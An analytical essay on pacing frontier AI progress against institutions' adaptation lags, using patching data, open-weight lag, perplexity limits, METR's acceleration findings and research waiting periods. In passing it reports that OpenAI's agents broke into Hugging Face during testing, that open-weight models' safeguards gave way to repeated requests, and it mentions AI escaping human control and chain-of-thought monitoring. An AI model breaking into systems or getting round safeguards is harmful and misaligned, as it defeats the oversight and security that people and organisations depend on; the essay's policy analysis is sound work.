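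The later figures are hard to interpret. The security company VulnCheck points out that Anthropic's dashboard eventually showed 421 patched findings, while the ledger behind it listed 202. Schneier thinks there is "something fishy" about the data and criticises Anthropic for withholding details.

Companies that fix their own code seem to patch flaws faster. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, those using it patched over 2,100 flaws, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Anthropic says open-source projects are slower because they usually depend on volunteers and have to coordinate with whoever reported the flaw. The lag in open-source patching may therefore reflect a shortage of paid maintainers, which money could relieve, as it might have at the US vulnerability database.

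The last step, installing patches, is slow for a minority of systems. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Saeed Abbasi (2026) analyses more than a billion records from the security company Qualys, covering only flaws that attackers are known to have used. In 2025, the median time from detecting such a flaw on a machine to fixing it was nine days. But 28 days after CISA added a flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws, 35% of cases were still open, up from 27% a year earlier. About 9% had no realistic prospect of being fixed.

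Abbasi concludes that patching by people has reached its limit and that no additional staff or tools can close the gap. He recommends automation, which Qualys promotes. His figures are better evidence of a limit on how fast people can patch than on how much they can patch. In the first year of the data, organisations fixed about 38 million cases within 28 days, and in 2025 they fixed about 343 million, nine times as many. This overstates the increase in work, because each case is one flaw on one machine and a single update can fix thousands of machines. Still, the number of open cases grew because the total rose nearly eightfold, not because defenders slowed down.

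All of these data predate the latest models, according to Barchart's copy of Verizon's announcement. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has since warned of a coming "patch wave" as AI uncovers many hidden flaws in quick succession (The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*).

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly, the most dangerous within three days, and to postpone work on the others. ABA Banking Journal's *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that at one agency the most dangerous flaws made up only 1% of the total, and most patches could wait for the next system upgrade. CISA is shortening the lag for the flaws with the smallest tolerable gap and accepting longer lags for the rest.

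The deadlines may be too short. Tod Beardsley, who used to lead vulnerability response at CISA, warned before the order that overly tight deadlines can overwhelm IT teams and make them worse at setting priorities. Kristen Smith (2026) reports in *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Push Federal Agencies Toward Faster Vulnerability Patching* that agencies did better in the past when they had slightly more time. A patch also doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside the network, so agencies have to check for break-ins too.

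### The adaptation buffer

How much time defenders have depends on when attackers get access to the same capability. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner introduced the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) for the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

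The buffer exists because the first model with a given skill is expensive to train, but the cost of matching that model quickly falls and the buffer ends. Toner notes that a capability that required a world-class computing cluster often needs only a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She identifies two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay a capability's spread, for example by keeping a model private, or researchers can predict the capability earlier so that preparations start sooner.

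One can estimate the buffer for cyber capability by comparing closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of 4 to 7 months for recent models, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On cyber ranges, it matched a closed model almost seven months older.

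Suppose that defenders have to finish adapting before the capability spreads. The tolerable gap is then the progress that AI makes during the buffer, or growth × buffer. Putting this into the formula gives

load = (growth × lag) ÷ (growth × buffer) = lag ÷ buffer

With a buffer of 4 to 7 months, or about 122 to 213 days, the measured times give these loads:

| What defenders have to do | Time (days) | Load with a 4-month buffer | Load with a 7-month buffer |
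|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the median exploited flaw after detecting it | 9 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Fix 65% of exploited flaws after CISA lists them | 28 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Write a patch in 90 days and give users 45 days to install it | 135 | 1.1 | 0.63 |
| Prepare federal agencies for CISA's new deadlines | 180 | 1.5 | 0.85 |

Anthropic describes the 90 and 45 days as the software industry's customary limits, and the 180 days come from Smith (2026), *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. The buffer is long enough for the typical patch, but perhaps not for a difficult patch or for an organisation that has to change how it works. No buffer is long enough for the 9% of cases that nobody is likely to fix. The figures also leave out the time it takes to find a flaw, which matters most for old flaws that nobody has noticed.

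Because growth cancels out, slowing the frontier doesn't reduce this load unless it also lengthens the buffer. That depends on why open-weight models trail the frontier. If their developers always need about six months to copy an advance, the buffer stays at six months however slowly the frontier moves. If they trail by a fixed amount of capability, halving the growth rate doubles the buffer.

On AISI's figures, a lag of 6 to 10 months was 0.75 to 1.25 doublings at the earlier doubling time of 8 months. At 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months is 0.85 to 1.5 doublings. The lag became shorter in months but not in doublings, as one would expect if open-weight models trail by a roughly fixed amount of capability. With so few models, this is only suggestive. Developers of open-weight models would also have to slow down. If a rule applied only to the leading companies, their competitors could catch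 up and shrink the buffer.

The next buffer may be longer. AISI warns that its results don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. In a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin at developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw (The Decoder). But a closed model doesn't guarantee a buffer if attackers can get around its safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of models as capable as Mythos Preview.

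### Domains with slower measured change

In biology, AI's measured effect on novices' laboratory work was much smaller. In a randomised trial in 2025, 5.2% of novices with access to AI models completed a set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference was about one person. The trial therefore provides no evidence that AI helped, but it was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

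The results were different for written plans. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for a difficult virology procedure as those with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI's internal studies also found that, with AI's help, novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The findings may differ because novices can lack the practical skill to carry out even a good plan, because the studies used different tasks, models and kinds of help, or both. The randomised trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones could do better.

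The load can be high even when capability grows slowly. Suppose AI adds only 1 point a year to what novices can do in a laboratory, disease monitoring and vaccine production take five years to build up, and the tolerable gap is 2 points because a single misuse could kill many people. The load is then 1 × 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5, almost as high as the load for software patching in the earlier example.

Businesses are also changing slowly. In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate of growth, the share would double in about 28 months, roughly six times as long as AISI's February estimate for the cyber horizon. The two figures measure different things, since a firm counts as a user whether it relies on AI for everything or for a few emails. But AI displaces workers only when employers use it, so adoption is probably the better measure of growth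 for institutions that deal with unemployment or retraining.

### Why one average rate fits neither domain

In the example, patching can cope with capability growth of 10 points a year and schools with 14, so a regulator might set a single limit at the average, 12. Suppose developers slow down to meet that limit on average across the two domains, but cyber capability still grows three times as fast as the capabilities that matter to schools. Cyber capability then grows by 18 points a year and the others by 6.

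This is almost twice the tolerable rate for patching and less than half the tolerable rate for schools, where pupils, teachers and others who would benefit from better AI give up 8 points of tolerable progress every year. The regulator could therefore fail in both domains even if it hit the target exactly.

A better average wouldn't help, because as long as cyber capability grows three times as fast as the other capabilities, the average has to fall to 6.7 points a year to bring cyber growth down to 10. The other capabilities then grow by only 3.3 points a year.

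### Slowing everything or one domain

Setting the pace by the worst case reliably protects the binding institution, but it also delays uses of AI that other institutions could easily handle. Paying open-source maintainers might cost less than this delay. If that halved the patching lag, the permitted growth would double everywhere.

Separate limits for each domain would slow overall capability growth much less, if developers could apply them. Cyber capability would slow to 10 points a year, while the capabilities that matter to schools could keep growing at their present 10, which is below their limit of 14. However, regulators would need a reliable measure for each domain, and AISI's best-established test of cyber capability is already close to its ceiling.

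A more fundamental objection is that developers may be unable to slow one skill without slowing the others. They build general models rather than a separate one for each domain, so improvements in reasoning and programming make a model better at many tasks at once. Anthropic describes the cyber strength of Mythos Preview as "a direct result" of its broader ability to understand and modify complex software. The same skill helps it repair programs and find weaknesses in them.

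The strength of this objection depends on how much of the progress is specific to cyber tasks. Suppose that 24 of the 30 points a year come from general improvements and 6 from training on cyber tasks. If developers drop the cyber training, growth falls only to 24 points, still more than twice the limit of 10. To meet the limit, they also have to slow general progress to about 42% of its former rate, which is only slightly better than the 33% required if they slowed everything equally. If the proportions were reversed, dropping the cyber training would cut growth to 6 points, and developers would meet the limit without slowing general progress.

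Nobody has published such a breakdown for a frontier model. Anthropic's description suggests the general share is large, but a company that makes general models has an interest in presenting their skills as inseparable.

### Restricting access

Even if a developer can't separate skills during training, it can control how people use them. A general model can refuse hacking requests from the public while helping verified security teams. Under its Cyber Verification Program, for example, Anthropic lets professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. The relevant growth rate for misuse is then that of the capabilities attackers can use, which may be slower than growth at the frontier.

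Such restrictions hinder defenders. Finding flaws is the same activity whether the person intends to fix them or exploit them, and an independent maintainer may not qualify for access that a large company gets easily. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that restrictions on access impede beneficial uses as well as harmful ones, and predicts that restrictions will become less feasible as more developers build advanced AI. It proposes complementing them with adaptation, which means reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of use. Backups and recovery plans, for example, limit the damage from a successful attack, so they increase the tolerable gap.

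Toner is more critical of restrictions that are meant to last. She responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards. She argues that as the computing power needed for a given skill falls, such a regime has to monitor more people and still becomes less effective. She does support limited delays that give defenders time to prepare.

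Her argument is strong for cyber capability, where open-weight models trail closed models by months. Developers can't withdraw weights once they are public, and AISI found that the safeguards on the open-weight models it tested were hardly an obstacle. DeepSeek's V4-Pro usually complied after a few repeated requests. A simulated attack that cost about $85 with a closed Anthropic model cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

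A temporary restriction therefore makes sense for a skill like hacking, provided that defenders use the time. The case for slowing general progress is stronger when the buffer is too short for the slowest essential preparations, or when the danger doesn't come from users. Toner excludes from her argument the risk that AI systems escape human control, because people have little experience of adapting to anything like it. Restricting public access to a model does little to reduce that risk, since the model can already cause harm while its developer is testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

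## OpenAI's perplexity proposal and the choice of a unit

Most of the loads and target rates in the earlier examples were in points on an imaginary scale. A regulator needs a real unit to enforce a rate. Ideally, outsiders could measure it, developers couldn't easily game it, its meaning would stay the same as AI improves, and it would track the work AI creates for institutions. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

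### How perplexity works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To test a model, researchers take text that was not in its training data and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually followed. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

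and perplexity is e raised to this number. Suppose a model gave the three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, so on average it was as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. Its log-perplexity is 1.39. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

Pachocki's OpenAI essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives scores for several generations of the company's models. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms.

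| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 could usefully reason in writing, step by step |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | "Transformative capabilities" in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Further transformative capabilities, of an unknown kind |

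These scores measure only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Developers then use other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, to draw out particular skills. Pachocki believes that surprising new capabilities come mainly from pretraining. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. The tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, but researchers can keep measuring prediction.

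Pachocki also worries that AI will soon improve pretraining. OpenAI had given its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before the model at 0.76 began solving them one after another. He thinks a similarly rapid series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He is arguing by analogy, and he concedes that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does.

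The scores don't predict which capability will appear when, as Pachocki himself says. *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, a discussion of GPT-3, raised a similar objection to an older text-prediction test, that the scores didn't explain why a model at 0.80 was useful when one at 0.90 was largely useless. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematical results but asks how much of the correlation arises simply because everything about AI improves over time.

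### Limits that wait for better monitoring

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not exceed it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which looks for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

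In Leicht's terms, this is a safety gate rather than a speed limit. The average pace is the distance between two limits divided by the time needed to reach the milestone. If the limits were 0.07 apart and each milestone took two years, log-perplexity could fall by an average of 0.035 a year. If researchers needed only six months, it could fall by 0.14 a year. The proposal accounts only for the adaptation lag of the people who monitor AI, so courts and schools might still be far behind when the gate opens.

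The proposal doesn't specify a first limit or a start date (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*). It also leaves open how to measure the milestone and who would verify it, as Reuters noted, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Sam Altman endorsed the idea of common limits and called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". But neither the essay nor TechCrunch's report on it mentions another developer agreeing to such limits (The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026)).

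Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to the score of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Reporting the score is a step towards a shared measure, but Microsoft has not committed to a limit. Mowshowitz suspects that securities law may keep Anthropic from publishing its scores before 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market listing ends.

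### What perplexity misses

Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz observes that published perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, the models became able to do much longer software tasks. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures this as a time horizon, usually at a 50% success rate. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports estimated time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 6 hours for GPT-5.2, a roughly 90-fold increase. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed almost all of that growth.

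Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose model A's tokens average 4 bytes, or about four characters, and its log-perplexity per token is 0.80. Model B's tokens average 5 bytes and its log-perplexity per token is 0.95. B has a worse score per token because each of its tokens contains more text to predict. Per byte, B scores 0.19 and A scores 0.20, so B is slightly better. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's tokens and test set, and Suleyman suggests that companies report scores per byte.

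The same problem may affect OpenAI's own graph. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change in its tokens after GPT-4. If the newer tokens each cover more text, pretraining improved more than the flat stretch of the graph suggests. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but says OpenAI admits it has little test text.

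A third weakness is that nobody knows the lowest achievable log-perplexity. Even a perfect model couldn't predict every token, because text contains surprises. If the floor is 0.6, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 removes about a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of it. A steady fall in log-perplexity could therefore bring ever larger jumps in capability. Pachocki expects smaller gains to matter more as models approach the floor.

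A limit would also give developers, who normally want good scores on the test, a reason to want bad ones. A company could leave some code out of pretraining and add it at a later stage, or shift its effort to reasoning. An agreed test set can't prevent this unless inspectors also see how the company trains its models.

### The other candidates

Training compute, which Epoch AI estimated to be growing about fourfold a year, is easier to verify than perplexity but doesn't capture improvements in algorithms. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe large gains on science and mathematics tests in 2025 that came mostly without larger training runs. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

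The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) captures gains from both pretraining and reasoning. The best score has been rising by about 15 points a year. Growth became 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Outsiders can calculate the index for any model they can test, and its many benchmarks make it harder to manipulate than a single test. But its points have no everyday meaning. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that such scores are useful for comparisons but don't predict what will happen when models reach a particular score.

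METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. It rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, doubling every 4.7 months on average. Measured from OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, the average doubling time is 3.4 months. A doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year, is a reasonable round figure.

The horizon for any single model is much less certain than the trend. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. The horizon also depends on the required success rate, so a rule based on horizons would have to specify that rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80% (The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*).

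Another candidate is the amount of AI research that AI does. OpenAI's researchers use 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. An agent's workday may produce a breakthrough or nothing useful, and only the company has the records. This figure is more useful as a warning that progress may speed up than as a measure of progress.

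Deployment is the measure closest to what institutions experience, but its growth depends heavily on what one counts. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. The share of US firms using AI has grown far more slowly, by about 35% a year in the Census Bureau's surveys. Capability can also grow faster than use. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) cited a report that improvements to OpenAI's models no longer mattered much to the average ChatGPT user.

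| Unit | Current pace | Can outsiders measure it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Down at least 0.15 since GPT-4, mostly in 2026 | Only with access to the base model | Misses gains from reasoning |
| Training compute | Fourfold a year | Largely | Misses better algorithms |
| ECI | About 15 points a year | For released models | Points have no everyday meaning |
| Time horizon | About eightfold a year | For released models | Tidy software tasks, wide error margins |
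| AI's share of research | 3.1 agent-days per human day at OpenAI | No | Counts activity, not results |
| Deployment | From 35% a year (firms) to eightfold (revenue) | Largely | Rises only after release |

### METR's report on acceleration at Anthropic

Outside measurements miss models that companies haven't released. METR studied such models at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. It had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models' benchmark scores, and it interviewed staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints part of the report in German.

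The main numerical evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the earlier rate had been 15 points a year, the new one would be about 28, with a plausible range of 22 to 42. An institution with a five-year lag would eventually trail by about 140 points instead of 75.

The public models alone provide less clear evidence of acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz thinks their results could reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate. The unreleased models make this interpretation hard to defend. Including the newest ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. A regulator who tested only released models might therefore notice an acceleration months late.

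METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though with great uncertainty (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). A cap on compute growth would not by itself have prevented the acceleration.

The report also shows why productivity is a poor unit. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company.

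METR may have overestimated the acceleration. The benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and progress on messier work could be slower (Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*). Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. But METR may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. It found no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

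Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The concern is reasonable, but it would apply to any pacing rule based on internal measurements. Either companies must share the data with an inspector whom the public trusts, or the rule must use units that outsiders can measure.

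### When a constant pace is exponential

If the ECI gains 15 points a year while the time horizon doubles every four months, one doubling corresponds to 5 points.

Suppose a regulator limits growth on the index to 15 points a year when the best model has a time horizon of 1 hour. If the correspondence holds, a steady rise of 15 points a year allows a horizon of 8 hours after one year, 64 after two and 512 after three. At 512 hours, the best model can do software tasks that take a person about three months of full-time work.

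Another regulator starts with a horizon of 8 hours and allows it to grow by 8 hours a year. The first year's increase, from 8 to 16 hours, is one doubling and corresponds to 5 index points. The second year's corresponds to 2.9 points and the third's to 2.1. Both regulators have set a constant pace, but under the second rule progress on the index slows toward zero.

The data don't determine which description is right. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits trends to the ECI itself but to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which turns steady doubling into a straight line. This is a sensible way to look for acceleration, but it doesn't show that each doubling creates the same amount of work for an institution.

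The number of ECI points that corresponds to a doubling of METR's horizon may also change. Epoch AI found that ECI growth sped up by 90% in 2024, while growth in METR's horizon sped up by only 40%. If both figures are right, a doubling of the horizon corresponds to about a third more ECI points than it did before the speed-up. However, *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizon growth also became twice as fast, which would leave the number of points per doubling almost unchanged.

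### Falling behind by a constant ratio

Exponential growth also changes the result of the simple model. Let C be the time horizon of the best AI and A the horizon that an institution can cope with. C grows at a continuous rate g, and the institution again closes the gap at a speed of (C − A)/τ. Eventually, A grows at the same rate as C, so

g × A = (C − A)/τ

Rearranging this gives

C/A = 1 + gτ

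With a doubling every four months, g is 3 × ln 2, or about 2.08 a year. If the institution's lag is one year, the frontier settles at about 3.1 times what the institution can handle:

| Year | Frontier horizon (hours) | What the institution can handle (hours) | Gap (hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 64 | 21 | 43 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 512 | 166 | 346 | 3.1 |

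The ratio stays the same, but the gap grows eightfold every year. If people can tolerate only a fixed gap in hours, any exponential growth will eventually exceed it, however slow. If they can instead tolerate a fixed ratio R, the fastest steady growth is

g = (R − 1)/τ

With a tolerable ratio of 4 and a lag of one year, the horizon could double every 2.8 months, faster than it does now. With a lag of five years, it could double only about every 14 months.

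This calculation depends on how the institution catches up. If the institution instead reacts to each advance after a fixed delay of τ, the ratio is e^(gτ). At the current pace, the ratio is 8 instead of 3.1 for a one-year lag, and about 33,000 instead of 11 for a five-year lag. With an exponential unit, a historian therefore needs to know both how long the lag is and how the institution catches up, because the same lag can be manageable or hopeless. The length of the lag is enough in a unit that grows linearly, where both kinds of institution trail by the same distance.

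Keeping even the ratio constant requires the institution in the table to add 2.3 hours to what it can handle in the first year, 18 in the second and 146 in the third. An agency with a fixed throughput, measured in hours, could not do this, so the ratio would grow as well. In index points, the same agency would only have to add 15 each year.

### Relating a unit to an institution's workload

The important quantity is how much extra work an institution faces when AI improves by one unit. A court's workload is the number and difficulty of its cases. An unused model produces no lawsuits, so the court could relate its workload to deployment more easily than to any test score.

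A school could make some use of time horizons. Once a model can reliably write an essay that takes pupils three hours, the school has to change how it assesses them, but growth in the time horizon from 3 hours to 30 adds little to this problem. The school's work of adapting comes in steps, and neither hours nor doublings describe it well.

METR's horizons also come from software tasks that differ from most of the work of schools and courts. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists some of the differences, which METR acknowledges. Computers score every task, none involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of scarce resources. A 12-hour horizon on such tasks doesn't show that a model could handle a 12-hour legal case.

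A regulator's work depends on how many models and products it has to examine and how much each differs from the last. Bengio and colleagues had similar work on the International AI Safety Report, which informs governments about AI's capabilities and risks. They published the first edition in January 2025 and had to add an update before the next one because an annual report was too slow. They had to cover new kinds of training and new abilities, and could not have worked out from a count of index points how much to rewrite.

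The US National Vulnerability Database offers the best evidence of a link between capability and workload. In October 2026, it received about four times as many new flaws as a year earlier. At the current pace, the time horizon would have grown eightfold in that year and the ECI would have risen 15 points. If the pattern continued, every 15-point rise would quadruple the database's intake, so even steady growth in the ECI would make the workload grow exponentially. But this is a single pair of figures from a year with one large jump, and AI was probably not the only cause.

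A regulator could set the limit in a unit that developers can measure before release, such as the ECI, and count filings, flaws or benefit claims to see how much work each increase in capability creates. After several years, it might have enough data to estimate how much each institution's workload grows per unit of capability. The counts rise only once people are using a model, so the regulator would still have to guess the workload in advance for a capability that could cause serious harm within weeks.

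## Waiting periods and compute caps: how much delay each rule buys

Of two proposals from November 2026, one makes developers wait a number of days before they use a new model for research, and the other limits the share of their computing power that goes into such research. Waiting days and computing shares are easier to measure than capability, but neither rule sets a rate of progress. Comparing either rule with an adaptation lag therefore requires estimating how much later a given capability would arrive under it.

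### The waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five principles for US legislation on frontier AI. The first three require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators embedded in each company. The fourth is a waiting period, "set at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen this period substantially. The fifth would let authorities block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching safety measures.

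Anthropic is trying a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. According to Mynavi News, the company may still use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. Anthropic had also planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but postponed this until January at the earliest, a delay of six weeks or more.

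Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days but doesn't derive the figure in that passage. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. Mynavi News reports that the wait would give human researchers time to study a new model, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports his view that even a limited delay would stop a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. These are reasons to have a wait, but they don't favour 60 days over 30 or 300. They also concern research inside AI companies, not the time that courts or legislatures need.

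The time evaluators need to examine a model could set the length of the waiting period. If they need six weeks, a 60-day wait is long enough, but a 14-day wait is too short.

The pretraining delay has a clearer basis, because its length depends on specific work. Anthropic first wants to protect its model weights better and improve alignment, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. It says the delay helped it move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check the original start date or the new one. It also points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October.

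The waiting period restricts only research. A company could sell a new model on the first day of the period, so customers and attackers might get it as early as they would without the rule. Outside institutions would gain time only because later models would be delayed.

### How a wait turns into a delay

A 60-day wait can delay progress by less than 60 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model. The delay depends on how much faster they would have worked with the new one.

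Suppose each model doubles the speed of research, and every step from one model to the next takes 120 days of work at today's speed. The table shows the day a company finishes each model.

| | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 270-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Model 2 | 180 | 187 | 210 | 240 |
| Model 3 | 210 | 224 | 270 | 360 |
| Model 4 | 225 | 246 | 300 | 435 |
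| Delay to model 4 (days) | 0 | 21 | 75 | 210 |

With a 14-day wait, the company works at half its possible speed for 14 days after each model, which costs it seven days. In general, if the wait ends before the next model is ready, the loss per model is

wait × (1 − 1/m)

where m is the factor by which the new model speeds up research. If m is only 1.1, a 60-day wait costs about five days per model.

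The relative slowdown grows once new models would otherwise arrive faster than the waits expire. With a 60-day wait, researchers have to use model 2 to build model 4, which takes 30 days instead of 15. Building model 5 would also take 30 days, instead of seven and a half. A waiting period therefore has little effect on slow progress but restrains the kind of acceleration that Amodei fears.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculates that waiting 14 days for each of six more generations would delay progress by 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. He deliberately assumes that all progress stops during each wait. If research continued at half speed, the delay would be only 42 days. Häggström also criticises Amodei for making the longer wait conditional on a guarantee that competitors will do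 the same.

### Estimates from the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, simulates this feedback in more detail. In its computer model, better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. The delay from a rule is how much later AI reaches a milestone with the rule than without it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the results for two milestones: AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates their work, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

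| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland stresses their high uncertainty. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Their results are similar to Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, because both used the AI Futures model.

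The estimates for 60 to 90 days assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could avoid the wait by making a series of improvements that are each too small to trigger it. To prevent this, a law would have to define how much improvement counts, which again requires a unit of capability.

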